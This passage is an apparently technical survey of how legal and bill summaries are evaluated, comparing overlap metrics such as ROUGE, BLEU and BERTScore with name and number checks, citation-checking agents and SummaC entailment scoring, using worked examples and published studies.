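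| Summary | Supported by the bill? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: duty turned into permission | No | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| A: wrong agency and amount | No | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| C: invented registry | No | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| B: correct paraphrase | Yes | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The only correct summary comes last on all three scores by a wide margin. Summary C contains the whole reference before it adds the apprenticeship registry, so its recall is 1.0, which would be a perfect score under Lin's original recall-only formula.

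Word order has little effect on these scores. The sentence "The bill requires states to award grants of up to $5 million to the Secretary of Labor" has the states paying the federal government, but it uses the same 17 words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 1.0. Its ROUGE-2 score is 0.81, higher than Summary A's. Lin gave a similar example with "police killed the gunman" as the reference. "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score, because the only word pair each shares with the reference is "the gunman". Their ROUGE-L scores do differ, at 0.75 and 0.5.

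### BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed an earlier overlap metric for machine translation. BLEU is the geometric mean of four precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$, for sequences of one to four words, multiplied by a penalty for short output:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The penalty BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/s}$ if it is shorter. Summary D gets 0.85, Summary C 0.72 and Summary A 0.64. Summary B gets zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and one zero makes the whole product zero. These scores partly reflect a misuse of BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues meant for averages over a whole set of texts. They warned that scores for single sentences would often differ from human judgment.

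Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, tried to fix several weaknesses of BLEU. METEOR also matches words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and words that a dictionary lists as synonyms. It then combines precision and recall with most of the weight on recall, and subtracts up to half of the result if the matching words are scattered:

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}\right).$$

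A chunk is an unbroken run of matching words. In the example, Summary C, which invents a registry, scores highest because recall is weighted heavily. It gets 0.97, compared with 0.94 for D, 0.88 for A and 0.25 for B. Matching synonyms does little to raise Summary B's score because B restructures the sentence, from the Secretary awarding money to states receiving it, instead of replacing words one for one.

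BERTScore goes further and compares meanings, or tries to. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, and words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. For recall, the program finds the closest vector in the summary for each word of the reference, and averages these similarities:

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{j}\; \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,$$

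where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ are the vectors for words of the reference and the summary, scaled to length 1. Precision does the same in the other direction, and F1 combines them as before.

Comparing word vectors helps with paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses the reference "people like foreign cars" as an example. BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence repeats two words from the reference. Vectors can connect "foreign" with "imported". BERTScore also performed better than older metrics on sentence pairs designed to mislead them, and Summary B would probably do much better on it than on ROUGE.

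Vectors can be close for words that appear in similar contexts but differ in legal meaning. "Labor" and "Commerce" both follow "Secretary of", "$5" and "$50" both come before "million", and "may" and "shall" both come between an official and a verb. The BERTScore formula doesn't require the vectors for such words to be far apart. If, for illustration, the similarity were 0.8 for the two departments and 0.9 for the two amounts, and the other 15 words of Summary A matched perfectly, its recall would be 16.7/17, or 0.98. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations and image captions, not on legal amounts or duties, so how close these vectors are in bill summaries is an open question.

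Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight. With this version, a wrong agency could lower the score more, since "Labor" appears in only some summaries. The error in Summary D would lower it less, because verbs like "requires" and "allows" occur throughout summaries of legislation and would get low weights.

### Why a wrong summary can score well

These examples are each one sentence long, which makes the scores look more sensitive to errors than they are on real summaries, where each error is a smaller share of the text. BillSum's reference summaries average 208 words, so if a model's summary is equally long, one wrong word lowers its ROUGE-1 by about half a point on a scale of 100. Naming the wrong agency and multiplying the amount by ten would together lower it by about one point, and so would writing "gives" instead of "awards" twice. ROUGE-1 weights every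 word equally, regardless of its legal effect.

Summary C shows a separate problem, which weighting the words wouldn't solve. Replace its invented clause with a true one of the same length:

> The bill requires the Secretary of Labor to award grants of up to $5 million to states unless they received section 12 funds.

This summary is better than the example reference because it includes the fact that some states can't apply. But it scores the same as Summary C on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Both summaries add six words that aren't in the reference. Only the bill shows which addition is accurate, and ROUGE doesn't compare summaries with the bill.

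For the same reason, ROUGE can penalise a summary for copying a figure exactly from the bill. If a summary matched the example reference except that it gave the amount as "$5,000,000", as the bill does, its ROUGE-1 would fall to 0.91, which is lower than the score for turning the duty into a choice.

The reference summary may also be flawed. BillSum's official summary omits the exception to the funding cap for women's business centres, so a model's summary that included it would score lower on precision. Where a EUR-Lex-Sum reference covers acts missing from the source, a model's summary that happened to match the reference's wording would gain points for unsupported statements.

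More references would help a little. Lin's program scores a summary against each reference and keeps the best result, so adding a reference phrased like Summary B would raise Summary B's score. Papineni and colleagues found that a professional-quality human translation scored only 0.26 on BLEU against two references and 0.35 against four, which suggests how much the wording of good writing can vary. But BillSum and EUR-Lex-Sum generally offer one reference per source in each language.

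Stock legal phrasing raises the scores of bad summaries. A summary of an entirely different bill, "The bill requires the Secretary of Defense to award contracts of up to $9 million to shipyards", gets a ROUGE-1 of 13/17, or 0.76, against the example reference, twice the score of the correct paraphrase. The agency, the thing awarded, the amount and the recipients are all wrong, but the stock phrasing is the same. A model trained on official summaries learns such phrasing quickly, which can raise its ROUGE score considerably without making it more accurate.

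### Comparisons with human judgment

Invented examples can show that a failure is possible, but finding out how often it happens requires checking real summaries by hand and comparing the results with the scores. Maynez and colleagues did this in 2020 with models that are now very old. They took 500 BBC articles, each with four one-sentence summaries by models and one by the journalist. For each of the 2,500 summaries, three trained annotators marked any words that the article did not support.

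They then calculated the rank correlation between each automatic score and the human judgments of faithfulness. A value of 1 means the two put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. ROUGE-1 reached 0.20, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L 0.16, and BERTScore 0.19. An entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, reached a moderate 0.43 by comparing the summary with the article. All the correlations were weaker with human judgments of whether a summary was true in the world, at 0.13 for ROUGE-1 and 0.26 for the entailment model.

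Individual cases look much like the example bill. For the article on the London mayoral race, one model's summary gave Zac Goldsmith the wrong first name and party, and described him as winning an election that hadn't yet taken place. It scored 46 on ROUGE-1, while the summary with the "Former London mayor" error scored 35. The faithful summary did score highest, at 67.

Maynez and colleagues also used the entailment model to pick the best of the four machine summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single model. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so anyone choosing a system by ROUGE alone would have rejected the change.

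This experiment may show ROUGE near its worst. The journalists' sentences used as references were introductions to the articles, not summaries written to a standard, and 76.9% of them contained something that all three annotators marked as unsupported. Similarity to such a reference is weak evidence that a summary is faithful to the article. Official summaries of bills and judgments are probably better references.

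*CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) pairs about 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions from 1815 to 2019 with their official summaries, known as syllabuses. A lawyer employed by the Court writes each syllabus and the Justices approve it, which makes it a highly authoritative reference summary.

They compared two models from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B, a far smaller open model. They tuned GPT-4 Turbo's prompt for a high ROUGE-2 score and tested Mistral 7B both as released and after further training on 5,455 opinions and syllabuses. They also scored human summaries from Oyez, a public website on the Court, and Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The test set had 622 cases, but only 156 had Westlaw summaries. The scores below are out of 100.

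| Summary | Average words | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, further trained | 447 | 63.3 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 71.2 | 37.1 | 45.1 | 64.6 |
| Oyez | 332 | 64.0 | 35.1 | 41.6 | 62.9 |
| Westlaw | 142 | 71.5 | 20.5 | 29.4 | 59.9 |
| Mistral 7B, as released | 126 | 64.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 | 54.0 |

The further-trained Mistral also led on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L F1. Second- and third-year law students then read opinions and five summaries of each, without knowing who or what had written them. They ranked the summaries, most often preferring GPT-4's, and counted false statements. They found at least one factual error in roughly 20% of the Mistral summaries, while GPT-4's were about as accurate as the official syllabuses and Oyez's summaries.

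Some of Mistral's errors were serious. One summary said that a trial court had held the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional, when the court had rejected every one of the prisoner's arguments. Another cited "Sherbert v. Velelline", which doesn't exist, instead of *Sherbert v. Verner*. GPT-4 made subtler mistakes, such as reporting that the Court had rejected a state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol, when the Court had assumed that the interest was valid and decided the case on other grounds.

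Length probably explains much of the disagreement. The official syllabuses for these cases average 750 words, so a longer summary has more chances to match them, and the F1 scores in the table roughly follow the word counts. GPT-4 had the higher precision on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore. At these lengths, one wrong word lowers a Mistral summary's ROUGE-1 score by about 0.17 points. Mistral's three-point lead equals about 18 matching words, far more than it could lose by getting a case name wrong.

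The study has limits. The students completed only 57 readings of 33 different cases and found ten errors in Mistral's summaries, so the 20% is a rough figure. They were also not yet practising lawyers. Heddaya and colleagues did not calculate how well ROUGE tracks the number of errors, but they did show that the system with the highest overlap scores also made the most factual errors among the systems whose summaries the students read.

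Their results also raise doubts about using the official syllabuses as the reference. On every measure except factual accuracy, the students ranked the syllabuses level with the model-written summaries or below them. A score for similarity to the syllabus therefore partly measures similarity to a text that readers like less.

Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, removed about half of the weights from several older models to reduce the computing needed to run them. The pruned models generally produced less unsupported content, apparently because they stayed closer to the wording of the source. But on one news collection, pruning lowered the ROUGE-1 score of Llama-2 7B from 38.9 to 34.0.

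*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 14 metrics on seven collections with over 1,500 human-graded summaries, including summaries of government and legal documents. ROUGE and BLEU correlated weakly or even negatively with the human grades. LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade a summary, matched those grades substantially better, especially on writing quality. The study focuses on evaluation without reference summaries, so it may be a harsher test of ROUGE than the usual comparison with a reference. Its finding on LLM judges conflicts with *CaseSumm*, where a judge built on GPT-4o agreed with the students better than ROUGE did on clarity, but no better overall.

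### What overlap scores can show

ROUGE can be useful for measuring what Lin designed it to measure, which is content coverage, or how much of a human-written summary a machine's summary contains. Lin validated the scores against human ratings of coverage, and those raters, like ROUGE, compared summaries with other summaries. For 100-word summaries of single news articles, the correlation between systems' average ROUGE-2 scores and their average human ratings was 0.84 in the 2001 contest and 0.99 in 2002. It was often much lower for summaries of several articles at once.

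Coverage matters for bills as well. Suppose a model writes only "The bill requires the Secretary of Labor to award grants to states". Every word is in the reference, so precision is 1.0, but recall is 12/17, or 0.71, because the five words that give the cap are missing. *CaseSumm* supports using ROUGE to measure coverage. The correlation between ROUGE-L and the students' rankings for including all the relevant information was 0.57, higher than for any version of the LLM judge. The correlation with their rankings for leaving out irrelevant information was −0.26.

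A low recall is therefore a reason to check a summary for omissions, though it can be a false alarm. Summary B has a recall of only 0.35, yet it includes both the agency and the cap. A high recall doesn't show that the summary's statements are correct.

A coverage score also guards against a weakness of faithfulness checks. Maynez and colleagues note that a system could score well on an entailment model by copying the first sentence of every source, since that sentence always follows from the source. For the example bill, a summary that said only "No State may receive more than $5,000,000" would be faithful but nearly useless. They concluded that such checks need a reference-based score, such as ROUGE, alongside them.

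The other good argument for overlap metrics is that they are much better at comparing systems than at judging single texts. Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on Chinese-to-English translation. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.96 when they averaged scores over all of a system's output, but only 0.33 sentence by sentence. Averaging cancels out much of the luck in whether a writer chooses the reference's words. That helps a research team somewhat when it is choosing between two versions of a summariser, but it doesn't help a legislative aide who has one summary of one bill.

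Even whole systems can rank differently on coverage and faithfulness. In the 2020 experiment on BBC articles, the model with the highest ROUGE score was also the most often faithful, but the other three ranked in opposite orders on the two measures, although their ROUGE scores did not differ significantly. In *CaseSumm*, the system with the highest ROUGE score was not the most faithful.

### Use in recent legal research

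Researchers still report ROUGE for legal summaries. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), which covers Indian court judgments in English and Hindi, uses ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L to measure how well a model's summary matches the reference. It also uses BERTScore and, for English, a new version whose vectors come from a model trained on Indian legal text. These vectors may represent legal terms better, but BERTScore still compares the summary with the reference, so a true detail missing from the reference and an invented one can get similar scores.

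Other researchers have given ROUGE less weight. Janakiraman and Ghoraani (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization*, compared 17 models on seven collections, including 30 documents from BillSum. ROUGE made up 15% of their quality score, BERTScore 25%, an LLM judge 25%, and an automatic check against the source 35%, so 40% of the score still depended on similarity to a reference. They also limited summaries to 50, 100 or 150 tokens, well short of BillSum's references. A 50-token summary has perhaps 40 words, and even if every word matched a reference of average length, its ROUGE-1 could not exceed about 0.32.

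Some legal researchers now grade summaries by hand or by individual facts. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) grades language, relevance, completeness and correctness separately, and concludes that its summaries were not yet good enough for practical use. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) calls the inadequacy of ROUGE and BLEU for legal summaries a critical finding across the literature, and builds its tool around a list of facts that a summary should contain.

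The depositions paper also describes a method in which a language model compares answers drawn from the reference summary with those from the model's summary. This could catch the error in Summary A, since "Who awards the grants?" would get two different answers, and it would not lower Summary B's score for its wording. But if all the questions come from the reference, none will be about an apprenticeship registry.

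## Checking names, amounts, dates and section numbers

A check can catch additions such as the invented registry only if it starts from the model's summary and looks for support in the source. The simplest check of this kind covers only names, numbers, dates and legal citations, which a program can pick out and compare almost mechanically. It needs no reference summary and is good at finding wrong amounts, but it doesn't detect when a name appears in the wrong role.

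### The procedure

The program works in four steps:

1. Extract every name, number, date and legal citation from the summary.
2. Convert each one to a common form, and do the same in the source, so that "$5 million" and "$5,000,000" become the same value.
3. Look for each item in the source.
4. Report the share found, and list the items that are missing.

Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023), in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs*, used two such shares to score summaries of court judgments:

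$$\text{NEPrec} = \frac{\text{names in the summary that also occur in the source}}{\text{names in the summary}}$$

$$\text{NumPrec} = \frac{\text{numbers in the summary that also occur in the source}}{\text{numbers in the summary}}$$

Both range from 0 to 1. NumPrec covers dates, section numbers, sums of money and prison terms. Neither definition includes the conversion in step 2.

Numbers are easy to extract, but to find names the program needs a named-entity recogniser, a model that marks people, organisations and places in a text. Deroy and colleagues used the one in spaCy, a general-purpose library, and warned that NEPrec is only as accurate as the recogniser, which can make mistakes on Indian judgments. *AugAbEx* (2025) describes an alternative, LegalNER, trained to find 14 kinds of legal entity in those judgments. If the recogniser misses a name in the summary, the program never checks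 it. If it finds a name in the summary but misses it in the source, the program wrongly flags the name as an error. Searching the full text of the source, instead of a list of recognised names, avoids these false alarms.

Legal citations follow fixed formats, so simple text patterns can find most of them. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026) tested such patterns on 200 Ukrainian court decisions. All 1,903 citations the patterns found were genuine, but the patterns found only 791 of 920 citations already on record, which suggests they miss some.

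### The four example summaries

The number check catches the $50 million in Summary A, because the only numbers in the example bill are 5,000,000 and 12. The name check passes the Secretary of Commerce, because the bill mentions the Secretary, though only as someone to consult.

Summary B, the correct paraphrase, scores lower than Summary A if the program skips the conversion and compares the words as written. Neither "Labor Department" nor "$5 million" appears in that form in the bill, so both of Summary B's scores are zero.

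| Summary | NEPrec, as written | NumPrec, as written | NEPrec, common form | NumPrec, common form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong agency and amount | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: correct paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: invented registry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: duty turned into permission | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the conversion, the number check rejects all four summaries, only because the bill writes out its zeros. With the conversion, it rejects only Summary A, and the procedure misses the other three errors. A recogniser would probably not mark "national apprenticeship registry" as a name, since it is in lower case, and the only error in Summary D is a verb.

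### Converting to a common form

Amounts can be converted by arithmetic. Dates need a single format, and "sec. 12", "§ 12" and "section 12" should all become the same reference. Names need a list of equivalents, which the program's designer has to choose. Treating "Labor Department" as equivalent to "Secretary of Labor" removes the false alarm in Summary B. But a bill may give one job to the Secretary and another to the department's inspector general, and a program that treats both as "Labor" won't detect when a summary swaps them.

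The program should also compare whole values. If it strips out the commas and searches for "50", it will find a match inside "5000000" and pass Summary A.

The program should also compare amounts with amounts and section numbers with section numbers. In one example from *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2024), a model wrote that a British agency had tried to recover £4.5m from a woman. The judgment mentions US$2.5m and clause 4.5 of a settlement deed, which is probably where the model got its figure. A program that searches only for the number 4.5 will find it in the clause number and pass the wrong amount. Similarly, in a long bill with, say, 40 sections, "section 21" will pass even if it is the wrong section.

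Some correct figures will still fail the check because they don't appear in the text. If a bill authorises $10 million a year for five years, a summary might give the total of $50 million, and someone has to check that sum.

Data in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation* (Akani, Favre and colleagues, 2023) show how much the conversion matters. The researchers inspected 290 names and quantities from 50 news summaries by BART, the older summarisation model. Half matched the article exactly and half did not. Based on the paper's percentages, about 86 of the 145 without an exact match were variants, such as a date in a different format, and about 59 were absent from the article. The annotators judged 71% of these 59 to be hallucinations and could infer the other 29% from the article, as a reader can infer "USA" from "New York".

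A check for exact matches would have raised 145 alarms, of which about 42, or 29%, were hallucinations. With a perfect conversion, the same 42 would have made up 71% of the alarms, so a reviewer checking every alarm would have spent far less time on false ones.

### Names in the wrong role

Akani and colleagues also found that BART had misused about 10% of the names that did appear in the article. Looking up each name in the article would catch none of these errors. Their sample was chosen to include unusually many names missing from the article, but in the larger set of summaries it came from, fewer than 5% of names were missing. At that rate, misused names that pass the check would outnumber invented names that fail it by about three to one. This is a rough estimate based on an old model and news articles, and the ratio may be higher today if newer models invent fewer names and misuse more.

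This kind of mistake can happen in many places in a legal text. In summarizing an Indian contempt case, ChatGPT reported that the court had found R. Chari, M. K. Ramamurthi and two others guilty, when they were actually the appellants' lawyers. Deroy and colleagues, who found the error in 2023, noted that such mistakes are very hard to detect automatically. Another model wrote that a firm had sold castor oil to itself. In both cases, every name in the model's sentence appears in the judgment it was summarizing.

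A simple improvement is to have the program show the passage where it found each name. For Summary A, it would return "in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce", and a reviewer would see at once that this official doesn't award anything. This works less well when a bill defines "the Secretary" once and uses the short form afterward, because the full name may appear only in the definition, far from the duty. Properly checking who does what requires comparing whole statements.

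### Scores for judgments and government reports

The two studies by Deroy and colleagues are the main evidence on how these scores behave on legal summaries. Both used models from before 2025, so their figures are out of date. The 2023 study covered 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments. The 2024 study added 100 UK Supreme Court judgments and 100 reports by two US government bodies, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service.

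The general-purpose models were GPT-3.5 (then the model behind ChatGPT), text-davinci-003, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. Two smaller models, Legal-Pegasus and Legal-LED, were trained to summarise using US securities lawsuits. For comparison, the studies included extractive programs such as CaseSummarizer.

For each collection, three senior law students rated five systems' summaries of 25 documents on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written each summary. The table compares their average ratings for factual accuracy with the automatic scores that Deroy and colleagues reported in 2024. SummaC is an entailment score, which estimates how well each sentence of a summary follows from the source.

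| System | ROUGE-2 F1 | NEPrec | NumPrec | SummaC | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK judgments** | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5, long pieces | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 4.06 |
| Legal-Pegasus, further trained | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 3.90 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5, short pieces | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 3.68 |
| CaseSummarizer | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.62 |
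| **US government reports** | | | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 3.89 |
| Legal-Pegasus, further trained | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.56 |
| GPT-3.5, short pieces | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 3.43 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 3.40 |
| CaseSummarizer | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.26 |

ROUGE did badly again. The system that the students found most accurate on UK judgments had the lowest ROUGE-2 score of the five. NEPrec did better among the models that wrote their own sentences. It ranked them in the same order as the students did on government reports, and in nearly the same order on UK judgments. On Indian judgments, its ranking matched theirs only on the best system.

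CaseSummarizer copies its sentences from the source, so it automatically scores 1 on all three source checks, yet the students rated it the least accurate of the five on both collections in the table. Perhaps its sentences misled them out of context, or perhaps they marked down text that was hard to follow. The ratings are only moderately reliable, since the students' agreement on factual accuracy was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

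A score of 0.90 also leaves room for errors. GPT-3.5's summaries contained 16.5 names on average, so at 0.90 each would have one or two names that the program couldn't find in the judgment. Some of the unmatched items were serious errors. GPT-3.5 cited a section of the Indian Penal Code that the judgment never mentions. text-davinci-003 described one of two Moroccan women as Tunisian. Legal-LED placed Indian cases in a federal court in New York, an error carried over from its training. Further training on 7,030 Indian judgments and their summaries raised its NEPrec from 0.72 to 0.83 and its NumPrec from 0.82 to 0.98, and its summaries no longer mentioned the New York court.

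A model can also raise its score by including fewer names. A summary that says only "The bill creates a grant programme" has no names or numbers that could be wrong. When Deroy and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to avoid hallucinations and inconsistencies, its NEPrec on Indian judgments rose from 0.90 to 0.92, but the average number of names fell from 16.5 to 13.9.

*Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* reports more recent figures, from a different collection of Indian judgments. Further training on legal text raised the NEPrec of T5-large, a small older model, from 0.65 to 0.84, but that of Gemma 2 2B only from 0.47 to 0.48. GPT-4 scored 0.76, whereas GPT-4 Turbo scored up to 0.94 in the 2024 study, which also used Indian judgments and the same name recogniser. The judgments and the versions of GPT-4 differed, so it's hard to say what caused the gap. But with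 a pass mark of, say, 0.9, GPT-4 would fail in the newer study, while GPT-4 Turbo's best score would pass in the 2024 one.

### Replacing a wrong name with the closest one

If a name is missing from the source, a program could try to correct it. Deroy and colleagues built a simple version. It turns every name and number into a vector, using a language model, and replaces each missing item $e$ with the most similar item in the source:

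$$e' = \arg\max_{v \in V} \cos(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{v}),$$

where $V$ is the set of names and numbers in the source and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The program replaces numbers only with numbers.

In one summary it correctly changed 26,500 rupees to 29,500, the sum an accused man had demanded for vacating a flat. In another it replaced a judge's garbled name with the right one, but the corrected sentence still dates the judgment to February 2020, decades too late.

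For GPT-3.5's summaries of UK judgments, the repair raised NEPrec from 0.90 to 0.96 and NumPrec from 0.95 to 0.99. This is weak evidence that the replacements were right, because the program inserts only items that occur in the source, so both scores should rise even if it picks the wrong ones. ROUGE-2 and SummaC, which don't rise automatically, went up by 0.004 and 0.013.

The repair can also make an error harder to find. If a summary of the example bill names the Secretary of Education as the official who awards the grants, the lookup catches the error because that official doesn't appear in the bill. The repair then substitutes the Secretary of Labor or the Secretary of Commerce based on how similar the titles are, which has nothing to do with who awards the grants. If it substitutes Commerce, the summary is still wrong, but the lookup no longer catches the error because the Secretary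 of Commerce does appear in the bill.

Invented details have no correct replacement. If a summary adds "beginning in fiscal year 2027", the program can only replace 2027 with 5,000,000 or 12. If a summary correctly mentions a related law, the kind of addition that Bendahman and colleagues wanted models to make, the program would replace it with the name of a different law. It seems much safer to show the closest match to a reviewer as a suggestion.

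Akani and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing among whole summaries. They generated 77 for each article and kept those with the fewest missing names. On BBC articles, this cut the share of missing names from 28% with the usual method to 7%. But annotators who checked the summaries of ten articles found that only 62% of the names were used correctly, up from 49%.

### False citations planted in legal briefs

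If a summary cites a law or case outside its source, the program has to check the citation elsewhere. *Who Checks the Citations?* (June 2026) tested how well models can do this. It used 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them. It also used 300 statements of what a case had decided, written by older models, and the researchers checked each of these by hand. Of the 4,499 citations in total, 1,107 contain an error.

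Most of the detectors were agents, meaning models that can use tools over many steps. They could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The table gives the percentage of errors that four of them found in the 390 test excerpts.

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 100 | 94 | 100 | 58 |
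| Case name and citation don't match | 100 | 84 | 100 | 49 |
| Altered quotation | 95 | 72 | 79 | 31 |
| Misstated content | 83 | 66 | 60 | 46 |
| Wrong page number | 53 | 4 | 19 | 19 |
| All errors | 84 | 63 | 67 | 41 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 41 | 76 | 17 | 12 |

Without tools, GPT-5 found only 58% of the errors. Tools helped a good deal, but even with them, about three in five of the errors it flagged were false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

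Many false alarms arose because the free CourtListener database was incomplete. The test excerpts contain 132 correct citations that it doesn't list. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 66% of them as false and GPT-5 marked 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them in other ways, for example by finding another opinion that cited the same case. The database also lacks some page numbers, which helps explain the poor results on citations with wrong pages.

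Checking details that a summary takes from its own source is much easier, because the reviewer has the complete text and doesn't need a database. The results apply more directly to references to outside laws, such as the statute a bill amends, where a failed search may only mean that the database has a gap.

The perfect scores on invented cases probably overstate how well the detectors would work in ordinary use. The researchers made up those citations from nonexistent law reports and random numbers, which is a cruder error than changing Regulation 2017/1938 to 2017/1939. A smaller share of alarms would probably also be correct, because most collections of summaries will have fewer errors than one with errors planted in half the excerpts. GPT-5 caught every invented case but missed about one in six misstatements of what a real case says, and that difference is more likely to hold in ordinary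 use.

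## Checking each statement against the source

Looking up names and numbers misses errors such as the wrong agency in Summary A and the changed verb in Summary D. To find them, a program has to compare whole statements with the source. It can estimate whether the source implies each sentence, answer the same questions from both texts and compare the answers, or prompt a large language model to check the summary against the source. None of these methods needs a reference summary.

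### Scoring pairs of sentences

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Early attempts to check summaries with these models did poorly, and one achieved 52% accuracy when guessing would give 50%. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, attributed the poor results to the length of the inputs. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences but were being given whole documents. In one example, a model put the probability that a document implied its three-sentence summary at 0.91, though nothing in the document supported the third sentence. When they compared that sentence with each of the document's sentences separately, the probability never exceeded 0.04.

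Their checker, also called SummaC, splits the source into $M$ sentences and the summary into $N$, then runs the entailment model on every pair. Let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that source sentence $i$ implies summary sentence $j$. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, keeps the best support for each summary sentence and averages the results:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i} E_{ij}.$$

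In the same example, the best scores for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary gets 0.67.

Summary A has only one sentence, so there is nothing to average. The table gives made-up but plausible scores for it and for Summary B, the correct paraphrase.

| Text from the example bill | Summary A (wrong) | Summary B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1: Labor awards the grants | 0.05 | 0.30 |
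| Sentence 2: cap of $5,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Sentence 3: excluded states | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Best single sentence** | **0.05** | **0.30** |
| Sentences 1 and 2 as one block | 0.03 | 0.95 |

SummaC would rightly give Summary A a low score, but it would also give Summary B a low score, because the agency and the cap are in different sentences of the bill. Laban and colleagues foresaw this problem and tried splitting the source into two-sentence blocks, which raised accuracy on news summaries only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Larger blocks would fix the score for Summary B, whose two facts are in neighbouring sentences, but not for a correct summary sentence that combines facts from sections 3 and 40 of a bill.

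The simple version also depends heavily on one score. In a bill of 300 sentences, a false statement has 300 chances of an accidental match. The other version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 equal bins, counts the scores in each, multiplies every count by a learned weight and adds the results. With five bins instead of 50, the counts would be (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) for Summary A and (1, 2, 0, 0, 0) for Summary B. But a reviewer can no longer trace a low score to a particular source sentence.

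Researchers usually report how well a checker works as *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of two shares:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{unfaithful texts flagged}}{\text{all unfaithful texts}} + \frac{\text{faithful texts passed}}{\text{all faithful texts}}\right).$$

On six collections of news summaries with human labels, SummaC-Conv scored 74.4% and SummaC-ZS 72.1%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier checker and 50% for guessing. Even with a score near 75%, most of a checker's alarms can be false. If 20 of 200 summary sentences are unfaithful, a checker that gets 75% of each group right will flag 15 of the 20 unfaithful sentences and 45 of the 180 faithful ones, so three out of four alarms will be false.

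On a bill, this method should catch a wrong agency, a wrong amount or an invented clause, since no sentence of the bill supports them. But even a flawless entailment model could pass Summary D. Anyone who must do something is also allowed to do it, so "shall award grants" implies "is allowed to award grants", although most readers would take Summary D to mean that the Secretary has a choice.

SummaC can also miss exceptions because it measures only support. The first sentence of the example bill gives some support to "Every state may receive a grant." The third sentence contradicts that statement, but this doesn't lower its SummaC-ZS score. Laban and colleagues tried adding the contradiction scores, which changed accuracy on news by at most a point. Contradictions probably matter more in bills, where later provisions often limit earlier ones.

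An average score can also hide a bad sentence. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the summary still averages 0.89, so a reviewer learns more from the lowest score.

### Checkers trained for the task

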